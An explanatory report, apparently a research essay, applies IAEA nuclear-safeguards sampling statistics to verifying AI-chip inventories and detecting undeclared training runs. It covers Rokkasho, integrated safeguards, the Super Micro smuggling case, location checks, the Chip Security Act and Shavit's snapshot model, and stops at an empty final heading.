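An on-site laboratory gives inspectors results sooner than shipping samples abroad would, and they don't have to rely on the operator's analysis. The IAEA and Japan have jointly run one at Rokkasho since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. A second laboratory may also reveal a bias in the first. But both can make the same error if they analyze the same unrepresentative sample, and neither can measure plutonium stuck in the pipes.

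These measures restore a good deal of protection against a sudden theft, and they force anyone diverting material slowly to defeat several systems for months. But they don't provide the 95% assurance that a sampling plan can give for 8 kg in a store of countable containers. Any claim that the overall detection probability at a plant like Rokkasho is high depends on judgments about instruments and hidden routes that inspectors can't confirm from the material balance.

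### Rokkasho in late 2026

Rokkasho is still unfinished, almost 30 years after its original completion date of 1997. According to CNIC, trials there produced 97 kg of plutonium in 2006 and 1,650 kg in 2007. A 1% error in the 2007 figure would be about two significant quantities. JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, reports that Japan recovered no plutonium by reprocessing in 2025.

The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, has postponed completion 27 times, and its deadline is now the end of March 2027. In May 2026, the governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, predicted that completion "will definitely be delayed" again (Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026)). The operator finished explaining its design and construction plans to the regulator in June, more than six months late. It expected to take another three to four months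 to prepare a revised application, and it was unclear when the review would end (Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026)). In July, a government official told the governor that completion might be delayed, and the governor asked for a more realistic schedule (Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026)).

Under the operator's January 2026 plan, the plant would separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030. A neighboring plant would start making reactor fuel from plutonium that year, using 2 tonnes. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives an expected error of 0.5% for plutonium fuel plants, so the material balance there would have a standard deviation of 10 kg, again more than one significant quantity.

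## The documentary record: IAEA sampling from the 1970s to integrated safeguards

The error that the IAEA expects at a plutonium plant is one of the fixed numerical standards the agency built up between the 1970s and the mid-1990s. Since then it has kept most of the arithmetic but become more flexible about how often inspectors visit and how likely they must be to detect a loss.

### From factory deliveries to hidden diversion

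Sampling plans came to safeguards from industry, where engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out acceptance sampling in the 1920s. In acceptance sampling, a buyer tests a random sample from each delivery and rejects the delivery if too many items are faulty. The buyer's risk of accepting a bad delivery corresponds to an inspector's β, and the risk of rejecting a good one corresponds to the false alarm probability, α.

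A buyer who expects a few dud light bulbs in every crate may tolerate one in the sample. If safeguards inspectors tolerated one defect in their usual sample of 470 from the 12,000 containers of uranium feed, a diverter would escape detection about 20% of the time instead of 5%. They would have to sample about 740 containers to get back to 5%.

Unlike defects in a batch of light bulbs, diversion can be planned to evade the sampling test. Stewart and Schneider's *Verification Sampling Techniques in a Safeguards Situation*, published in the third volume of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's journal, calls for sampling that is "adequate, robust and efficient" against the methods a diverter might use. In their scheme, a bad result leads to an investigation instead of a rejected delivery.

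The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, when safeguards covered only particular materials and plants. INFCIRC/153, the 1972 text on which comprehensive safeguards agreements are based, extended them to all of a state's peaceful nuclear material and listed random sampling as one way to keep costs down. But it did not specify significant quantities or detection probabilities, so the agency's planners had to set them.

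### Three volumes of statistics

The IAEA issued the first volume of its statistical manual in 1977 and revised it slightly in 1979. That volume covered probability, measurement errors and calibration. The second covered planning inspections, working on site and analyzing the results. In 1982 the agency published a third volume, which is the source of the uranium and plutonium examples above.

The IAEA explained that the first two volumes set out their procedures in "somewhat of a cookbook manner". An inspector could follow the steps and get a number without learning what the procedure assumed or where it would fail. The procedures were also largely unconnected. J. L. Jaech, of the American company Exxon Nuclear, and Rudolf Avenhaus rearranged the 13 chapters into four and replaced the step-by-step instructions with equations and the reasoning behind them, hoping inspectors would misapply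 the methods less often.

### The same criteria for every state

The manual explained how to calculate a sample size from a chosen goal amount and detection probability. Between 1988 and 1995, the agency developed the Safeguards Criteria, which standardized what inspectors should verify at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly, depending on the kind and amount of material.

The inspection goal for a facility had two components. For the quantity component, inspectors had to inspect enough to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity over the whole accounting period, and that the facility had not secretly produced or separated weapons-usable material. For the timeliness component, they had to return often enough during the year to detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity.

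How often inspectors returned depended on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7–10 days for plutonium metal, 1–3 weeks for plutonium oxide, 1–3 months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. It assumes that the state already has the necessary plants, has practiced on substitute materials, and has finished the other parts of the weapon.

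Few states could meet those conditions, but the agency applied the Criteria to all states because it assumed it couldn't rule out a hidden capability in any of them. It therefore checked spent fuel in a country with one reactor and no known way of extracting plutonium on the same schedule as in a country with a reprocessing industry.

### Iraq in 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with a mandate from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had also built an undeclared nuclear program, which included facilities to enrich uranium.

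The earlier inspections could have been statistically sound. Suppose an analyst in 1990 had put the chance that Iraq had diverted declared material at 10%, and the chance that it had a separate secret program at the same figure. An inspection with a 90% detection probability that found no diversion would have reduced the first chance to about 1%. If the two were independent, the second would have stayed at 10%, however many declared items the inspectors measured.

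Inspectors still needed to check declared material as well as look for undeclared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, until the war interrupted the work.

In 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2 to find ways to test whether declarations were complete. It already had the legal authority for some measures, such as environmental sampling, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. Others needed each state's consent, and these became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report on activities outside ordinary accounting, such as uranium mining, and give inspectors access to more locations.

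None of this changes the sample-size formula, which applies only to declared items. By the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to NEI Magazine.

### What changed in the sampling

The new information affected sampling indirectly. In 1999 the agency drew its first "broader conclusion", a finding that all the nuclear material in a state, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities. If a state has no hidden plant for processing diverted material, detecting a diversion is less urgent, and inspectors can check the declared material less intensively. The agency adopted a framework for this combination of measures, which it calls integrated safeguards, in 2002.

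Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA at first used standard models for each type of facility, with some checks below the levels in the Safeguards Criteria. From 2011 it moved from these models toward a separate state-level approach for each country.

| | Safeguards Criteria | Integrated safeguards with a state-level approach |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 8 kg for plutonium | Unchanged |
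| Sample-size formula | Depends on N, x, M and β | Unchanged |
| Detection probability | Follows from the facility and material | The agency sets a target for the state |
| Inspection frequency | Fixed time limits for each material | Can be lower, with some visits at random |

The agency doesn't publish the plans for individual states, but the store of 360 plutonium containers illustrates how much the last two rows matter. The table below assumes that a diverter removes 8 kg just after an inspection, that the material stays missing and that inspectors draw a fresh sample on each visit. The samples for detection probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20% are 37, 12 and 4 containers.

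| Inspection plan | Measurements a year | Detection within one month | Within three months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 90% | 444 | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Monthly, 50% | 144 | 50% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| Monthly, 20% | 48 | 20% | 49% | 93% |
| Every three months, 50% | 48 | 0% | 50% | 94% |
| Yearly, 90% | 37 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The last three plans have similar chances of finding the loss within a year, for about a tenth of the work of the first, but they don't provide early warning. A 93% chance of detection within a year would be of little use if the state could finish a weapon in a few weeks, though the delay might be acceptable if it first had to build a reprocessing plant. Random visits would also prevent the diverter from timing the theft so precisely.

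To decide what is acceptable, the agency analyzes acquisition paths, the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain material for a bomb. In one example from its glossary, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared facility, and turns the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site. If the chances of detecting these steps were 50%, 50% and 60%, and were independent, the state would have a 10% chance of completing all three undetected. A sampling plan with a 50% target could therefore form part of a 90% overall chance of detection.

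But only the first of those figures could come from a sampling formula, and the others are judgments about intelligence, satellite images, access and luck. If the true chances for the second and third steps were 20% each, the overall figure would fall to 68%. The later steps also have to happen slowly enough for the agency to react.

A state-level approach doesn't always mean fewer inspections. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the agency had developed such approaches for 135 states with comprehensive agreements, but only 71 of them had the broader conclusion. These 135 states held 97% of the nuclear material under safeguards in states with comprehensive agreements. For states without a state-level approach, the agency still relies mainly on the Criteria. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, counts 71 states under integrated safeguards in 2024, out of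 75 with the broader conclusion.

### How much work inspectors do

The IAEA's totals don't show a fall in fieldwork under integrated safeguards. In 1982, the inspection effort agreed with states was about 11,000 inspector-days, a quarter of the 43,000 allowed. In 2023, IAEA staff spent 14,302 days in the field.

These two figures are a poor before-and-after comparison. The recent one includes travel and rest, and it covers plant design checks and Additional Protocol visits as well as inspections. The numbers of states, facilities and tonnes of material have also grown. One can't measure the saving from these totals without knowing how many days the Criteria would have required at today's facilities.

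Recent years are easier to compare. The first column below comes from an IAEA fact sheet in the 2021 American Nuclear Society conference file. The last column comes from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), which reports figures from a video shown at the meeting.

| | 2021 conference file | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification activities in the field | 3,011 | 3,136 | Nearly 3,000 |
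| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 | Not given |
| Environmental and nuclear material samples | 968 | 1,165 | Nearly 1,000 |
| Commercial satellite images | Not given | 1,768 | More than 2,800 |

Fieldwork has stayed roughly level, while the IAEA acquired nearly 60% more satellite images in 2025 than in 2023. This is consistent with a shift toward looking for undeclared activity, though the number of images is only a rough measure of effort.

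The older fact sheet lists 212,814 significant quantities of nuclear material at 1,314 facilities and other locations, an average of about 160 significant quantities and ten days of fieldwork per location. The material is much more concentrated than this average implies. When the agency published the 2024 figures, Massimo Aparo, the head of its safeguards department, said that the amount is still growing.

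The IAEA describes its inspectorate as a core group of over 275 people, which works out to roughly 50 days each in the field a year. Spending from its regular safeguards budget rose 6.3% in 2023 to €161.8 million, but IAEA managers write that funding hasn't kept pace with the work. A measurement that adds little in one country therefore uses time and money that could be put to better use in another.

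### Equal targets or adjusted ones

The main advantage of a fixed target is that anyone who knows the target and what a store holds can calculate how many items inspectors should measure. Two states with identical stores can see that they get identical treatment. This matters under a treaty that already requires inspections of some members and not of others.

Outsiders can no longer make that check once the agency adjusts targets by state, because its state-level approaches and annual plans are internal documents. From 2012, Russia and several other member states pressed the agency on how it would keep political judgments out of them. The agency responded with reports to its Board in 2013 and 2014. The 2014 report stated that the approach created no new rights or obligations for either side.

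The agency's main protection against bias is a closed list of six factors. They are the type of safeguards agreement and conclusion, the state's nuclear industry and technical abilities, the quality of its accounting system, the measures inspectors can use there, its cooperation, and the agency's past experience in the country. IAEA guidance calls all six objective and excludes guesses about a state's intentions from the path analysis. Some are factual, such as whether a protocol is in force. "The nature and scope of cooperation" is easier to dispute, even when the evidence is a record of late reports or refused visits.

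Supporters of adjusted targets can reply that using the same targets for every state never protected equally against diversion. Under the Criteria, the amount of fieldwork depended on how much material a state declared, so a country with a large and open nuclear industry received far more inspection than one with a few declared items and a secret program. The law did not demand uniformity either, since INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to consider a state's fuel cycle and the effectiveness of its accounting system when deciding how much to inspect.

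Moving measurements from one state to another is harder to justify. Suppose the agency can make 74 measurements across two states that each store 360 containers of plutonium. If it makes 37 in each, the detection probability is 90% in both. If it makes 12 in the first and 62 in the second, the probabilities are about 51% and 98%. This change increases the overall chance of catching a diversion only if the second state is nearly five times as likely to divert as the first. Few analysts could defend such a precise comparison of states.

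The case for integrated safeguards is stronger if the time saved goes into looking for undeclared activities, which more measurements of declared items would not reveal. The case still depends on the broader conclusion being right. If the agency has overlooked a secret plant, it will have relaxed its checks in a country where diverted material could quickly become a weapon. The agency reviews the evidence and renews its conclusions every year, which limits how long such a mistake can last but doesn't prevent it.

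The agency's safeguards department also checks its own work. It uses dedicated software to set targets consistently. In 2023 it reviewed every annual plan approved at the start of the year and evaluated how effectively inspectors had carried out 37 plans. Special teams within the department also reviewed the evaluations of three states.

For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states with comprehensive agreements, and that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in another 92. It drew no conclusion for 15 states with an outdated protocol that suspends most inspection rights. The published conclusions don't include detection probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether inspectors in a given state had a 90% or a 20% chance of noticing that a significant quantity was missing.

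## Modeling studies: checking an inventory of AI accelerators

Accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, are separate objects with serial numbers. Inspectors could therefore check a declared stock of them with the same kind of random sample that the IAEA uses for drums of plutonium powder. Researchers have proposed such checks to enforce export controls and verify possible international agreements on AI.

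### Who proposes checking chips

The United States requires a license to export its most advanced chips to China. Smugglers evade this requirement by buying chips through companies in third countries. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023) proposed ways to catch them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) develops several of its ideas into procedures that could start within about a year. In one, inspectors visit a data center and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with those reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

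In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) considers agreements between states, such as a hypothetical rule that developers must stop training a model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level. Mechanisms built into the chips would help verify compliance, and inspectors would check that the chips were present and had not been tampered with. Baker roughly estimates that these inspections would cost about the same as, or less than, those states already accept for nuclear material. Baker and colleagues later set out six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Avellar and Grunewald think export checks could be used to test methods for such agreements.

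Avellar and Grunewald don't specify how many serial numbers inspectors should read. The sample sizes below come from applying the IAEA's standard formula to a hypothetical inventory, not from any of these proposals.

### A registry of 100,000 chips

Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips of the same model, and inspectors can always tell whether a chip they check is the right one. For a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,000 chips, the formula gives 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) = 299.1, which rounds up to 300 checks. The table shows the results for other losses and detection targets.

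| Chips missing | Checks for 20% detection | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 7 | 24 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 223 | 691 | 2,277 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 2,207 | 6,697 | 20,568 | 25,887 |

At ten minutes per check, 300 checks take 50 hours and 2,952 take 492 hours, not counting travel. Whether a plan is practical therefore depends largely on the goal amount, M, which no agreement has set for chips. The IAEA could base its goal amount for plutonium, 8 kg, on the amount needed for a bomb, but the number of chips that would matter depends on what an agreement is meant to prevent and changes over time. Baker notes that a limit on computing power would ideally change as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for dangerous work. If 500 chips could do what once took 1,000, inspectors would need to make 598 checks instead of 300.

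The stock of chips is also growing. With M fixed at 1,000, a registry of a million chips requires 2,992 checks. If an agreement instead set M at 1% of the stock, the sample would stay at about 300, but the undetected loss could be ten times as large.

A real registry would list several models, so planners would have to measure M in computing power and treat each model as a stratum. Suppose 20,000 of the chips are new and the other 80,000 are each a quarter as powerful. If M equals the computing power of 1,000 new chips, a smuggler needs 1,000 new chips or 4,000 old ones. The formula gives 60 checks for each stratum, because both hold the same total computing power.

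Smugglers may prefer to take whole servers. If each server holds eight chips, the 100,000 chips are in 12,500 servers, and the samples for a 95% detection probability are as follows:

| Chips missing | Servers missing | Servers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 297 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 2,664 |

Inspectors who sample servers instead of individual chips have to visit almost as many servers as they would have checked chips, because a smuggler needs to take only an eighth as many servers as chips. The work at each server depends on whether a smuggler might take only some of its chips.

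### Three sizes of defect in a data center

The IAEA's three sizes of defect have rough counterparts among accelerators. This is only an analogy, but it helps match each kind of falsification with a check.

| Nuclear defect | Counterpart among accelerators | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | A chip or server is absent, or a dummy has replaced it | Serial number | Forged labels |
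| Partial | Some of a server's chips are absent, or weaker ones have replaced them | Cryptographic identity of every chip | Stolen keys, or answers from a chip elsewhere |
| Bias | Many chips fall slightly short of their declared performance or configuration | Timed computation | Error in the expected time |

Reading a serial number is quick, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers may be able to forge the numbers on chips and racks. They suggest screening the stock by serial number and confirming the results with attestation, in which a powered-on chip uses its unique secret key to prove its identity. An inspector can send the chip a random number to sign with that key, then check the signature against the manufacturer's records.

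A dummy has no key, but a smuggler could connect it to the internet, pass the inspector's number to the real chip in another country and send back that chip's signature. Inspectors could prevent this by disconnecting the server from outside networks before sending the number. They would still accept a false answer if the smuggler had extracted the key from the real chip.

Inspectors might save time by running a quick test on servers first, but the saving depends on which losses the test can detect. Suppose a smuggler wants 1,000 chips, and the quick test detects a loss only if all eight real chips in a server are gone. The smuggler can then avoid detection by the quick test by taking seven chips from each of 143 servers. To detect this, inspectors have to check the identity of all eight chips in 260 servers, nearly as many as the 297 that get the quick test. If the test can detect the loss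 of three or more chips, the smuggler can take at most two from each server without the test detecting it, and so has to open 500 servers. Inspectors then need full identity checks on only 75 servers. The first test has the same weakness as the viewer that a single remaining fuel pin can defeat.

To detect bias defects, inspectors could time a standard task on a sample of chips and compare the results with the times expected for the model. If all 100,000 chips are 1% slower than declared, the total shortfall equals 1,000 chips. Suppose times for sound chips vary with a standard deviation of 3%, and the expected time has a systematic error of 0.2%. The formula for the D statistic then gives 172 timings for 95% detection with a 5% false alarm probability. If the systematic error is above about 0.3%, no number of timings is enough to meet both targets. Planners would have to measure these errors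 in working data centers, where temperature and power settings may affect the times.

Bias defects matter little for smuggling, because a smuggler has to take whole chips. They could matter under an agreement that limited total computing capacity. An operator would then want to understate the speed of its chips, so inspectors would look for a surplus instead of a shortage.

Planners would also need to know how often each check reveals a defect. If a check had a 90% chance of revealing a missing chip, the sample would grow from 300 checks to 333. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of on-site inspections as high and of video inspections as medium, partly because AI can now generate false video. But these ratings aren't probabilities, so planners can't use them to correct a sample size.

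### The Super Micro case

A US criminal case shows the kind of diversion inspectors may face. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men associated with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker: co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that massive quantities went on to China in unmarked boxes.

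The defendants allegedly tried to deceive Super Micro's own compliance staff by setting out thousands of non-working replica servers where the buyer claimed to be storing its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse during a company audit in August 2025. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas again before a later Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers.

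*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the Commerce inspection to December 2025. It also describes allegations that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-center space for the servers. KION also reports allegations that one auditor was enjoying entertainment paid for by the buyer instead of doing the audit, and that Sun supplied photos and videos of the dummies.

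Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. The company is not a defendant.

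If the allegations are right, a larger sample would barely have helped the inspectors. Suppose half the servers in a warehouse are dummies. Five random checks have a 97% chance of including at least one dummy. But if inspectors only read stickers that look genuine, they could check every server and find nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald similarly want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and look for signs that somebody has moved the labels. They also want inspectors to check the credentials of the people showing them around, since the indictment describes a defendant posing as an assistant from a local law firm.

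The alleged losses were also large enough to detect with a small sample. According to the Department of Justice, at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If a server with eight chips cost $400,000, that would be 1,275 servers, or about 10,000 chips. Inspectors with a registry of 100,000 chips would need only 30 checks for a 95% chance of detecting such a loss, as long as each check could expose a dummy.

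### Registries and random return requests

Inspectors can draw a random sample only if they have a current list of the chips. BIS holds export records, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show cumulative shipments, not what each data center has now. Only foreign data centers in a special approval program have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, ideally including chips that a foreign buyer has resold to another country. That would require cooperation from resellers and governments, which BIS may not get everywhere.

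Even with a registry, travel could take more time than the checks. If the 100,000 chips are spread equally among 100 data centers, a random sample of 300 includes chips from about 95 of them. Inspectors could save time by visiting ten centers at random and checking every chip there, but a smuggler who took all 1,000 chips from one center would escape detection 90% of the time.

With random return requests, the chips travel instead of the inspectors:

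1. BIS or an approved auditor draws serial numbers at random from the registry.
2. The owner of each selected chip has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established shipping company.
3. Staff there check the chip's identity and look for replicas and swapped serial numbers.
4. BIS returns the chip. In the meantime, the owner can use a spare from a reserve stock.

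A late or missing chip leads to an investigation or a site inspection. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived, though a smuggler might be able to fly it back in time. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are missing, a sample of 300 includes only about three of them. If the smuggler had an independent 50% chance of returning each of them in time, the detection probability would fall from 95% to about 78%. A smuggler who could always meet the deadline would not be detected.

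Avellar and Grunewald argue that the program would add little to the work of replacing faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a stock of 100,000 would need 450 replacements a year. How much the program would add depends on the goal amount. If BIS carried out one round a year with a 95% target, a goal amount of 10,000 chips would require 30 returns, equal to 7% of the normal number of replacements. A goal amount of 1,000 would require two-thirds as many returns as replacements, and a goal amount of 100 would require more than six times as many.

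Smugglers could also hide missing chips by reporting them as broken. If such reports remove chips from the registry, 100 smuggled chips could go unnoticed among the year's 450 reported failures. To help catch this, owners could be required to keep broken chips until inspectors have drawn a sample. For a 95% chance of detecting 100 false reports among the 450, inspectors would need to inspect 14 of the chips.

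### Checking where a chip is

Location checks could cover every installed chip without anyone moving it. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a signed message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond through optical fiber and have to go both ways, so a reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 km. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over ordinary fiber.

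A slow reply is harder to interpret because the message may have taken a roundabout route. If inspectors accept slower replies to allow for ordinary network delays, a smuggler with a fast private line could make a distant chip appear close enough. Avellar and Grunewald mention both problems and add that someone who takes control of a landmark server can falsify the times. They suggest placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip to a location.

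So far, developers have tested a rudimentary version of the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

Location checks can't reach chips in transit or in storage, but they could greatly reduce the number of physical checks. Suppose 95,000 of the 100,000 chips respond from the right places and 5,000 don't respond. If the responses are genuine, any missing chips must be among the 5,000, and physically checking 15 of those gives a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,000. As with sealed containers, inspectors should also check some of the chips that appear to be in the right place. Another 22 checks among the 95,000 give a 20% chance of detecting 1,000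 false responses. The total is 37 physical checks instead of 300.

But a smuggler who can fake one reply can probably fake the rest, and the inspectors would then have only that 20% chance. The servers in the Super Micro case were supposedly in storage, so location checks would have counted them among the chips that didn't reply. Inspectors would then have had to find the dummies themselves, although thousands of expensive chips not replying for months would have been suspicious.

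### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Bill Huizenga's office. In June, Huizenga offered a version for the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-center chips. This could be periodic on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, location checks, or another method that provides significant confidence. The text doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or hardware changes, and it doesn't apply to chips inside the United States.

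It also sets no goal amount or detection probability. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits only have to be "periodic". Owners who know the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The June text has the same wording but doesn't stop the department from choosing random dates. Rehman also points out that the department may keep a record of each chip's location and user but doesn't have to. This gap is more serious for sampling, because without such a record inspectors would have no list to draw from.

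Staffing is another limit. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. These employees would work on regulations and license applications, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress, so companies or outside auditors would probably have to do most of the checking. The Super Micro allegations suggest that it is risky to rely on auditors whom the buyer can influence.

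The industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether location checks are ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm the account.

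The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, named it as one of three chip bills that would go into the Senate's version of the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defense package. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

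### Chips that nobody registered

In some ways, chips suit random sampling better than nuclear material does. Inspectors can count chips, whereas plutonium dust builds up in equipment and makes the total uncertain. Each chip can also authenticate itself, unlike a drum of powder. But a registered chip in the right rack may still be used for prohibited work, and a sample drawn from the register can't include a chip that was never registered.

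At sites they can enter, inspectors could look for unregistered chips by picking rack positions at random and looking up the chip in each one in the registry. If 500 of a data center's 10,000 chips were unregistered, inspectors who checked 60 positions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

To detect chips at unknown sites, inspectors would have to compare the registry with the manufacturers' records. If a company had sold 120,000 chips to buyers in a country and the registry listed only 100,000 there, someone would have to explain the difference. But this comparison would miss chips smuggled in from elsewhere, and it would require complete records from every manufacturer.

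The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq. It now uses a stronger system in states with an additional protocol, and Baker found no known major failure of that system. The system relies on wider access and tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, and inspectors of AI chips would probably need both.

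## Modeling studies: sampling data-center activity for undeclared training

An agreement on AI might restrict training but allow inference, which means running existing models. In training, developers create a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A registered chip can be used for training or inference, so inspectors looking for undeclared training have to sample what the chips do over time.

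### Chip-time as the population

The items to sample are now pieces of chip-time, such as one chip running for one hour. A defect is a piece the operator used for an undeclared training run.

A hypothetical site with 10,000 chips, not drawn from any of the proposals below, has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If the operator secretly trains a model on 10% of the chips for 10% of the year, the run uses 1% of those chip-hours. Inspectors who check n random chip-hours, and always recognize training when they see it, miss the run with probability 0.99^n. This probability falls just below 5% at 299 checks. A site ten times as large would also need 299 checks if the run still used 1% of its chip-hours.

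Inspectors need fewer checks if each one covers more chip-time:

| What inspectors examine | Share that would reveal the run | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| One chip during one random hour | 1% | 299 |
| The whole site at one random moment | 10% | 29 |
| One random chip's record of the whole year | 10% | 29 |

The second row works like random inspections of a centrifuge plant. Shorter runs are harder to catch this way. A 30-day run occupies 8.2% of the year, so inspectors need to see the whole site at 35 random moments. The third row requires chips to record what they did.

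### Shavit's model

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to keep such records. It would work in four steps:

1. At random times, a chip's built-in software briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It also logs a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, including the code, the data and intermediate versions of the weights.
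3. In each monitoring period, inspectors pick chips at random. They check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors test whether it is genuine and whether the run obeyed the rules.

The size of a run, H, is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The operator owns C chips, each capable of a FLOP per day, and the run lasts T days. Each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, and a monitoring period lasts T_m days. If β is the acceptable chance of missing the run, the number of chips to inspect in each period is

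s = (ln β / ln(1 − q)) × (T_m/T), where q = (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fT_m))

The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, or a share H/(aTC) of the operator's chips. The other factor in q is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, that chance is 95%. Multiplying by T_m/T spreads the inspections over all the periods in the run.

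Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to reach a 90% detection probability. The figures below are for a year-long training run with inspections every 30 days. GPT-3 and PaLM are real language models, and the other three are projections.

| Model | Training (FLOP) | H100 chips needed for a year | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips owned | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
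|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

Large runs are easy to catch because they occupy many chips. The model assumes that the operator uses every chip at full speed, which favors the violator because the run then needs the fewest chips. It also assumes, in the inspector's favor, that the registry is complete and that one snapshot is enough to prove a violation. A snapshot taken before the run passed the legal limit can't prove a violation, because the operator could still have stopped in time. The stated detection probability therefore applies only to runs at least twice the size of the limit.

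### Longer runs and newer figures

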